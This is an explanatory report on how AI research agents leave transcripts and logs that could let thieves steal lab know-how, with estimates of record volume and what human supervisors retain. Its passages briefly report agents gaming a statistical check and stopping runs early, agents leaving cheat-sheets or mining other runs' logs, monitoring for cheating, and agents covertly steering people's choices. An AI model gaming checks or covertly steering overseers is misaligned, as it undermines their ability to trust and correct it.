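# How automated AI research turns researchers' know-how into records that can be stolen

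## Research secrets, tacit know-how and the argument about agents

AI companies make better models by using more computing power, collecting better data and finding better methods. The methods are partly secret. A company keeps them in its code and documents, and in the memories of the researchers who developed them, who may never have written down everything they know. Companies now give a growing share of this research to AI agents, which write code, run experiments and report results. Agents work in text that stays on disk. This leads to the argument that know-how is becoming easier to steal, because a spy who once had to get it from a researcher can now break in and copy thousands of files that contain it.

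### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Some insights concern how to train a model. One example is the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. Others apply after a model's main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Still others only make a finished model cheaper to run. The definition excludes computing power, raw data, the models themselves and public knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation.

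The smallest insights can be stated in a sentence. While Google was training PaLM, a large language model, the training became unstable dozens of times at irregular intervals, and the team could not find the cause. According to *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, the remedy was to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and skip the batches of data that might have caused the instability. One engineer could explain that to another in a short conversation. But a company's own training pipeline can be far larger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorize.

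They describe an insight by six properties.

| Property | Question | Effect on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it contain? | One person can memorise a short trick; a large system is harder to take |
| Access | How many people need it for their work? | Every extra person or device is another way in |
| Medium | Does it sit in code, documents, slides, weights or someone's head? | The medium decides which kinds of attack can reach it |
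| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | A rival may be able to copy it without stealing anything |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? | The more widely it works, the more a thief gains |
| Shelf life | How soon will rivals find it themselves, or something better replace it? | Some insights give an edge for weeks, others for years |

An insight's size, access, medium and observability affect how easily it leaks, while its transferability and shelf life affect its value to whoever gets it. There is no reason to expect valuable insights to be larger than others, and the RAND study found no strong link between value and ease of defence. For example, the attention mechanism central to the transformer is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

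The argument about agents is mainly about how research knowledge is stored. It doesn't require agents to discover different things from people, only that the same discoveries end up in files. Knowledge rarely moves cleanly from people's heads into files, because a training recipe can exist in code, internal documentation and its developers' heads at the same time. Each copy is open to a different kind of theft.

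A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file, and a thief with the necessary hardware can run the model the same day. A stolen insight doesn't give the thief a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. In RAND's example, someone who obtained the core of RLHF before its inventors published it could have made any language model they were able to train much more usable.

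Weights and secrets also call for different defences. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but it can hardly do the same with secrets that engineers discuss all day. The two also differ greatly in size. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, Dean (2025) counted a theft of secrets as serious if it took at least one of the ten most useful kilobytes of a month's findings, which is about a long paragraph of text. He assumed that the weights of a leading model take up about two terabytes. The separation is not perfect, since someone who holds the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

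### Tacit and codified knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a face or ride a bicycle, but almost none can state the rules they follow. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but has not written down and may be unable to state fully. Codified knowledge is what someone has put into text, code, drawings or data, so that others can copy it without the author's help.

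AI laboratories have plenty of tacit knowledge. During a training run, engineers watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The loss should fall, but occasionally it jumps. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* collects loss curves from real runs. In a 13-billion-parameter experiment that preceded the open model BLOOM, the loss spiked many times, sometimes enormously, but recovered quickly every time, so the engineers could ignore the spikes. In a 104-billion-parameter attempt, the loss also spiked and began to recover, but then it rose again and the run failed. Early on, the two cases can look much alike. Stopping a healthy run wastes expensive computing time, and so does continuing one that will fail. Engineers who have watched many runs get a feel for which spikes are harmless, but they may be able to explain only part of the rule to a colleague. The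 PaLM team's remedy for spikes is now codified, but knowing when to use it is still partly tacit.

A good deal of know-how, though, is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, took 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, and found that the papers fully specified just 45.4% of them. Liu and colleagues cite Polanyi and call the missing information tacit knowledge, which is a loose use of the term. About a quarter of the gaps were missing hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training starts, and these are easy to state. This matters for the argument about theft because an agent that logs its work will record every setting, but it is much less obvious that the log will capture the feel for when a spike is harmless.

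### What a research agent leaves behind

A research agent is an AI model that uses software tools to plan, write code, run experiments and report results over many steps. Someone gives it a goal, such as finding a training method that reaches the same loss with less computing power. The model writes a plan and then a program. Ordinary software runs the program and returns the output to the model as text, and the model decides what to try next. This loop repeats for hours or days. The transcript is the step-by-step record of instructions, messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Research records are everything the work leaves behind, including the transcript, generated code, experiment logs, notes and summaries.

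The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) keeps a detailed record of its work in a directory. The directory holds the agent's plans, which it commits before running the experiments that use them, along with a timeline of events, every human input, and each claim next to its evidence. It also contains each request the agent sent to an outside model, with the response and the cost, and a single program that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without any AI. The basic coding agent used for comparison in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) left similar but less organized records in one growing folder of interaction logs, analysis code, data, model outputs and figures.

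Developers have good reason to want these records, because a long-running agent needs notes to resume its work and people need something to check. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) advises logging everything and describes an agent that was told to record each technical decision with its rationale and never to delete or summarise an earlier log. Agents also create some records without being asked. In the experiments behind *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), runs of Anthropic's Claude twice saved cheat-sheets addressed to future runs on the same code. A run of OpenAI's Codex used a shared version-control database to find the logs of earlier runs and another agent's unfinished solution. The researchers then had to rebuild their setup so that each run started in a fresh copy with no history.

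Some evidence suggests that such records hold more than the finished paper does. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a language model could detect four methodological faults in the output of automated research systems, such as running many experiments and reporting only the favorable ones. The model did about as well as chance when it had only the paper, but significantly better when it also had the logs and code. It could then compare what the system reported with everything the system had tried, a comparison that a thief with the same records could also make.

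Records of failed experiments may also be worth stealing. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent. Papers usually leave failures out, but Liu and colleagues describe research with agents as "born digital and born textual", so a record of the failures remains. When they repackaged published work for agents, with fuller specifications and a record of what had failed, the share of questions about the work that agents answered correctly rose from 72.4% to 93.7%. Successful reproduction rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%.

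### The argument in six premises

The case that automated research makes know-how easier to steal needs all of the following. Each premise comes with the strongest doubt about it.

1. Agents do the research. People may still do the decisive part, such as judging whether a result is any good, a task for which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, turned to human researchers, who reviewed the papers that the agents produced.
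2. Their work leaves a record. Providers often hide or summarise a model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it produces before an answer, and a company can delete whatever else it keeps.
3. The record contains what mattered in the expertise. A log shows which choice an agent made, but the skill behind the choice may lie in the model's weights, or in the judgement of the person who set the task.
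4. A thief can copy the records in bulk. Bulk can also give the thief away, since terabytes leaving a network are far easier to notice than a sentence leaving in someone's memory.
5. The thief can find what matters and use it. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a training recipe is of little use to anyone who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.
6. Defenders cannot protect the records as well as they protect staff expertise. Staff expertise is itself poorly protected, for Dean reckoned that around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to insights and could probably reproduce them from memory.

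Automation changes both sides of the comparison in the sixth premise. Dean expected about 2,000 employees at the leading US company to have access to the most important findings through 2026. He thought the company could cut that number to 200, and then to about 100, once agents did most of the research. Rivals would then have fewer people to bribe or hire away, but the company would have more files to guard. If it guarded them well, its research might be safer from theft than before.

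### What a stolen insight is worth

RAND's case for taking the theft seriously rests on an estimate of how fast methods improve. Better methods let a company reach the same performance with less computing power, which has the same effect as owning more chips. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress roughly triples effective compute each year. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year ahead can do with 10,000 chips what a rival would need about 30,000 to do.

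The number comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the computing power needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a yearly gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8-fold. Their 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The data stop before the first reasoning models and well before agents did much research, and the tests measured only how well a model predicted text in two standard collections.

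More recent estimates leave the rate uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about threefold a year, but from the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them. In February 2026, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, gave a new estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and he suspected that much of the gain came from better data. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights includes methods of cleaning and selecting data, but not the data themselves.

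It is also unclear how many insights produced the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale), at 2023 levels of computing power, to the switch from an older architecture called the LSTM to the transformer. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both ideas are public, and both help far more in large training runs. In small runs, all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of only about eightfold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for a decade of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI cautions that the result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude of computing power. If it is even roughly right, a thief with few chips would gain much less from a stolen method than the threefold average, and most files in a stolen archive would contain nothing important.

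### Whether the spread of insights does harm

A developer loses money when its secrets leak, but whether anyone else is worse off is disputed. RAND takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect an insight from a given adversary. They note that leaking a technique for better medical reasoning would have very different consequences from leaking one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build.

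Situational Awareness, an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the most forceful case for secrecy. He argued that stolen secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger, and that the United States needs its lead partly to leave time for safety work. He also thought laboratories could protect these secrets, because probably only dozens of people at a given laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also want to limit the spread of advanced AI, but their reason is in tension with his. They consider an American race for dominance unacceptably dangerous and want governments to be able to halt frontier development everywhere, which is harder if the means of continuing it have spread.

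Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, took the side of openness in 2024, arguing that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve through outsiders' work. He was discussing the release of models, not research methods, but his point about scrutiny applies fairly well to methods too. Other writers doubt that secrecy achieves much. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that rivals work out each major advance sooner or later, so secrecy only delays them. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho doubts that copying innovations can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime.

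## What AI research agents write down

AI companies keep their research records private, but a public archive gives some idea of what they contain. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 study, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents based on 18 leading models work on 153 research runs. The archive it published contains the agents' transcripts (which it calls traces), their scratchpads, a ledger of the runs, reports from an automated monitor and the software that ran the experiment.

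The agents all had to speed up the training of a small language model with 124 million parameters, mostly by improving the optimiser, the part of a training program that decides how to adjust the weights after each batch of data. Their score was the number of training steps needed to bring the loss down to 3.28 on text outside the training data. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. They had eight high-end chips per run, no internet access and up to eight days.

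### One experiment and its records

A brief contains the agent's goal and the rules it has to follow. In the speedrun, the brief was a rulebook and a short message with orders to keep beating the current best and never stop to ask for help. A paper would also give the goal but would probably leave out most of the rules. Several of the rules came from experience. In earlier runs, some agents had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test and some had stopped training runs far too early, so the company banned both. A rival with the rulebook could avoid these problems without running into them first.

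The agent's plan lists what it intends to try, in order. Plans contain many ideas that never get tested, and papers seldom mention such ideas. In one speedrun transcript, the agent asked one helper agent to propose five further experiments, another to check the mathematics and rank possible changes, and a third to study the loss curves. The helpers' answers would give a thief a list of ideas to try, but no evidence that any of them works.

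An agent's reasons for a choice appear mainly in its reasoning trace and in the messages it writes between tool calls. In the run with the helpers, the training code changed unexpectedly, and the agent reasoned that a helper had probably edited the shared folder. It later instructed helpers to analyse only and not to edit files. The reason for this rule is in the reasoning trace, so someone who saw only the instructions would not learn it.

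The history of code changes can show which parts of a successful recipe matter. One agent wrote a function that switched off a piece of its optimiser for one group of weights at a time, a test called an ablation. A finished codebase contains the recipe but usually not the tests that justify each part. It also lacks the throwaway tools that agents build along the way, such as a function that applies a change, launches a run and restores the baseline.

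Run logs tie each result to the code that produced it. To claim a record in the speedrun, an agent had to run a script that trained the model eight times from fixed random seeds and saved the exact source code with all eight losses. A checking program that the agent could not alter accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, a margin that luck alone would reach about once in a thousand tries. The logs also show how noisy the results are. In 62 of roughly 100 runs, the agent measured how much the loss varied between seeds, and in 42 it found that the loss varied slightly even when it repeated the same recipe on the same seed. This second kind of noise is much smaller, so an agent that knows about it can detect differences between two recipes with far fewer runs by comparing them on one seed.

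A record of failed attempts can also show why an idea failed. An agent based on Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, tried to improve a routine inside the optimiser that evens out the size of updates in different directions. Its new settings came close to perfect in a small simulation, but in real training they did slightly worse than the old ones, with a loss of 3.28895 against 3.28684. Another Kimi K3 agent tested an optimiser called SOAP and got a very poor loss of 4.79. It used a simplified problem to find the fault, then brought the loss down to 3.57. It still dropped SOAP, because the standard optimiser reached about 3.31. The agent's log records both the fix and the reason for dropping SOAP, neither of which would appear in the final code.

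Agents write notes for their next session while the work is still unfinished, recording what they believe so far and where they plan to continue. In the speedrun, they kept these notes in scratchpads. One agent also saved a copy of a record-setting training script in its scratchpad and later started its ablations from that copy.

The last record is the summary. Most of what it contains is also in the other files, but it is short and someone has already picked out the main points. A good summary can state the main finding in less than a kilobyte, and Dean counted the loss of a single kilobyte as serious.

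### Why agents write so much

A language model can draw only on what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. When a long run fills the window, the software around the agent replaces the older text with a summary, in a process developers call compaction. The agent then loses any omitted details that it hasn't saved to a file. A new session starts with an empty window, so the agent has to read its old notes or repeat the work, whereas a person can remember an unfinished project overnight.

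Agents that work together also depend on text. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Working in parallel, the agents proposed and tested hypotheses and shared their findings with each other. Over 800 cumulative hours, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents had to exchange messages or files, which software can store, while the two researchers could talk in person.

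Reviewing agents' work also creates records. Prime Intellect had a language model audit every run once an hour, and stopped only after hundreds of reports had turned up no cheating. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged. Supervisors also add files. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents almost daily. One of them kept a file of research objectives and analytical preferences for the agent to consult at every review. Human colleagues learn much of this by working together, without writing it down.

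*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* also recommends logging rules that amount to an append-only record, in which new entries go at the end and old ones stay unchanged. If the agent revises a conclusion, the record keeps both the original and the correction. The agent can't delete a failed run, and a reviewer can see what information the agent had when it made a choice. This is good scientific practice, but it makes security harder because the file only grows, and the mistakes in it are among the things a rival would like to know.

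### What an outsider could learn from the archive

None of the runs in the speedrun archive produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found similar improvements, which resembled ones already in the literature, but their results differed greatly. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, closed 53.6%, and many others closed less than a quarter.

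Prime Intellect attributes the difference to how the models ran their experiments, which the transcripts show. The stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds instead of one and ran the full eight only when their noise estimate justified it. After adding an improvement, they retested the whole recipe and removed parts that no longer helped. They also retried changes that had failed. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tried to tune, and under the newer recipe the change set a record. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but helped together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

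Habits like these are close to what people mean by research skill, so the archive somewhat supports the premise that records contain more of the expertise than finished products do. But a description of good habits is much less than the ability to apply them to a new problem. The ranking also partly reflects luck, because two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps after a day. And the company doubts that methods from this kind of speedrun would necessarily work for training real models, which is what a thief would care about.

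Anthropic searched records of its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It then gave various models only the part of the session before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. By April, Anthropic's best model had beaten the human choice in 64% of cases. The test used only moments when the person had chosen badly, so it is not a fair comparison of people and models. But it does show that the records contained enough to reconstruct the situation at each decision and see how the decision turned out, so anyone who stole them could run the same test.

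### How much text there is

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure for November as 5.7.

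Use of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, has grown even faster. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the median output of its coding agent for users in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported bills of up to $23,000 a day in November.

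Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's own count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

Anthropic does not publish how many transcripts this work produces, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate the number from two figures it does publish. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and these make up between one and two of every thousand transcripts. The total is therefore between 50 million (100,000 ÷ 0.002) and 100 million (100,000 ÷ 0.001) transcripts a week. Both figures are rounded and cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, which employees may also use for things other than research.

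*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's search for security tests in which its models had reached the open internet. At the estimated rate, that many transcripts would be about five to ten weeks of output. This is at least consistent with the estimate, although the search may not have covered the same systems.

How much storage this takes depends on the length of a transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many transcripts from the institute's tests of older models ran to dozens of pages. We can estimate the total by assuming an average of 50 pages per transcript, or by starting from the number of agents and how fast they write. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes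 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, generating 130 billion tokens. That is about 148,000 tokens per agent per hour.

| Starting point | Assumptions | Plain text per week |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transcripts | 50 to 100 million transcripts, 50 pages each, 3 kilobytes a page | 7.5 to 15 terabytes |
| Number of agents | 30,000 agents working all 168 hours, 148,000 tokens an hour, 4 bytes a token | About 3 terabytes |

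The first estimate is probably too high. If 30,000 agents produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, each transcript would cover only three to six minutes of an agent's work, which is unlikely to fill 50 pages on average. The second estimate applies the pace of a mathematics project to ordinary research and leaves out most of the text that tools return to an agent. It could also be too high if the 30,000 agents include ones waiting for human input. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for such input, which would lower the estimate to about 0.6 terabytes.

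A reasonable guess is that the transcripts take up a few terabytes a week before compression, not counting experiment data or saved models. By Dean's figure, that could be as much space as the weights of a leading model. Individual projects are far smaller. At the same writing speed, the 800 agent-hours of Anthropic's supervision project would produce about half a gigabyte. A thief who knows which project to take therefore has a much easier job than one who has to copy everything and search it later.

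### What the records leave out

In the speedrun archive, Prime Intellect published reasoning streams only for the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The two best models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, are not open-weight, so outsiders can study what they did but not their full reasoning. A developer can keep the complete reasoning of its own models, so a thief who broke into its systems might find more than the public archive contains.

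Even complete reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that the stated reasons aren't the ones that led to the choice. A model can write a sensible argument for something it would have done anyway, and a reader can't easily tell. Other records are wrong because of inadequate tests or bugs. Weaker models in the speedrun rejected whole families of ideas after a test on one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a technique called row normalisation because of its own scaling bugs. A thief who trusted these logs might avoid a method that works.

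Compaction doesn't always remove detail from the stored record. If the software keeps the full transcript on disk and shortens only the copy in the agent's context window, a thief can read passages that the agent no longer has. If it saves only the shortened version, nobody can recover the missing detail. The first details lost may well include small observations that seemed unimportant when the agent wrote the summary.

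Some decisions never get into the files because people make them in conversation. In the supervision project, people at Anthropic chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction in August 2026. A transcript may begin with a two-line request and omit the hour-long discussion that led to it, in which people weighed the alternatives.

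Technical help, on the other hand, seems to be moving from conversation into text. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions, while colleagues reported that agents were very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Troubleshooting that engineers once did in conversation now tends to leave a transcript of the fault, the attempted fixes and the solution.

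The records are also so long that even their owners miss much of what is in them. All 12 people Suh and colleagues interviewed had trouble reconstructing what their agents had chosen and why, and all said they often or always felt overwhelmed by the amount of output. Their agents ran for anywhere from under half an hour to more than 19 hours. One agent discarded promising hypotheses without any visible reasoning. Another limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000, which the researcher discovered by accident. In a third case, one faulty line of code invalidated an experiment, and the researcher noticed only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. The final outputs left out directions the agents had abandoned, so anyone who wanted those had to search the log. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their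 working week to read everything their agents produce.

Better tools can make the same records easier to follow. Suh and colleagues built a workspace that turns a run into a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and a reason for each one it ruled out. They compared it with an ordinary chat workspace in a study with 14 researchers, who had the full transcript in both conditions. Participants reported that they understood the agent's decisions better with the tree and found the work much less demanding. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a test of whether participants understood the decisions correctly. Still, companies have a strong incentive to adopt such tools, and a thief who copied the tree along with the transcripts would get an index to the failed attempts and the reasons for dropping them.

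## What stays with the people who supervise the agents

Even when agents write the code and run the experiments, people choose the questions, judge the results, and correct agents that go wrong mid-task. They also know how the company's projects fit together. Transcripts contain little of this knowledge unless someone types it in. A thief who copied every file would therefore lack part of the expertise, and how much depends on how many decisions the company has handed to agents.

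Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers one way to track this, a scale that rates the company's research work from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In over 90% of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close human direction, and it was not fully autonomous in any part the company measured. In the 26%, therefore, agents make most of the detailed decisions, but people still supervise them.

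Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. It said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks some details of how it automates research are themselves worth protecting.

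### Choosing the questions

OpenAI found little high-level planning in its agents' output when it classified that output using a scheme from Epoch AI, which divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs.

However, the amount of text is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Cancelling a project can take one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did much of it. OpenAI provides more direct evidence, stating that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Pistillo and colleagues find the same across the leading companies, where the most consequential approvals rest with a very small group of chief scientists, chief executives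 and safety committees.

The division of labour is similar in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. People typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. If the same holds inside a laboratory, a company that loses an expert supervisor also gets less out of its agents.

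Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the human advantage as research taste, a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. But it also argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. If that is right, a company could lose some of its best judges of research and still advance quickly, and a thief could make substantial progress with the files alone.

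The human advantage may also be shrinking. Anthropic tested models on moments when a researcher had taken a detour. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The rise is more informative than either figure because every model faced the same moments.

### Judging the results

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could manage without human judgement. They worked with researchers who had two papers under submission to a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public, so an agent could not look up the findings. The papers' authors wrote down a central research question without hinting at a promising approach. An agent spent six days on the question and wrote a paper, which the authors graded as they would any other submission.

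One question was about the personas that language models adopt, including how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model that works with tables has drifted from its usual data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to spend on model use, plus rented chips and full internet access.

The agents completed all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of the 11 collaborators of the researchers who answered a survey question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People intervened three times during the runs, to work around a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

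Both papers were still clear rejections. On a scale of one to six, the persona paper got a two and the data-drift paper a one. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and even similar to their own early ideas, but that the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions unsupported.

The team spent more than 100 hours on the agents' logs, which showed where the agents' judgement had failed, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods. It got some basic positive results from a quick test of one, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The data-drift agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial datasets. It then argued that no such detector could exist and held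 that position for the rest of the run. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

Both agents could also send their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. But the reviewer listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims without redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A thief would find the decisive objections in these logs, but would need to know the field well enough to pick them out.

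Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset with drift, but it used up its budget in just over two days and again produced nothing novel.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had simply become stuck on an early idea. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model. A company may not need much open-ended research if it can make progress on problems with a measurable score, where agents do far better. The study is still good evidence that engineering can be competent and completely recorded, yet lead to a worthless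 conclusion.

### Correcting agents and connecting projects

Supervisors at OpenAI contribute to many of their agents' successes. The company used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks with a known outcome, and success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A brief clarification and a rescue from a dead end each count as an intervention, so the figure doesn't show how much expertise the interventions required.

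Supervisors also have to know how the projects fit together. OpenAI describes research as a chain in which people devise an improvement, write tests for it, build the systems to try it at scale, catch bugs and add it to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. An agent working on one step may have no reason to check whether its changes would break another team's experiment.

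Researchers used to pick up some of this knowledge by asking each other for help. At OpenAI, they now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Attendance at office hours has fallen too. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* described work before agents as "a gift economy of small favors", in which each request created some mutual awareness. The employee added that Claude is faster, but each request to it is a lost chance to collaborate with a person.

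OpenAI counted posts and attendance, which don't measure how well people understand each other's work. But if casual requests did spread that understanding, their decline leaves it with the few people whose job is to coordinate the projects. The technical answers now go into transcripts that a company can search, but the knowledge that a nearby colleague has the same problem may not be recorded anywhere.

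### Skills that staff stop practising

Researchers who hand detailed work to agents may lose the close understanding of code and systems that they need to find errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the ways automation could weaken human oversight. It also warns that if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people who face few checks could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities. The paper recommends that companies track how many researchers they have and how those researchers spend their time, which would also show how fast expertise is concentrating.

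Evidence of actual skill loss is limited. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews in August 2025. It found that AI was radically changing software developers' work, causing both hope and concern. Staff can report in a survey that they worry about their skills, but only testing the same people over time would show a decline. In 2026, one employee told the company that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. Another said of days when everything broke, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That employee had lost track of current projects, which can happen to someone whose skills are intact.

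People can also keep the authority to decide after they have stopped using much judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and the people working with them chose that option 86% of the time. They also quote an AI company's admission that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A supervisor who approves everything may appear to be the expert on a project while knowing little beyond its summary.

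Someone still has to be able to recognise when an agent is wrong, even though some other skills can be lost without harm. Chan and colleagues point out that high-level programming languages let developers write more complex software than they could in assembly, which is close to a machine's own instructions. Few programmers now need to write assembly. Compilers, the programs that translate high-level code for them, rarely make mistakes, but OpenAI's researchers still have to step in on many of their agents' long tasks.

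Skill loss has mixed effects on security. A researcher who can no longer rebuild a method from memory has less to offer a rival. But the researcher's own company can't do so either, so it will depend more on its transcripts and on the few people who can still interpret them. Such a company would lose a lot by deleting old records.

### Ten supervisors in place of 200 partial experts

Suppose a laboratory once had 200 researchers who each knew 5% of its important know-how, and now has ten supervisors who each know half of it. Dean predicted that access to the most important findings could shrink by the same factor of twenty, from 2,000 employees to 100. Spies would have far fewer people to recruit, bribe or hire away, but each one they won over would give them ten times as much know-how.

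Suppose also that spies approach every knowledgeable person, and that each has a 1% chance of cooperating in a given year. These assumptions give the following results.

| | 200 partial experts | 10 supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of recruits a year | 2 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one recruit in a year | 87% | 10% |
| Expected loss, as a share of all know-how | 10% | 5% |
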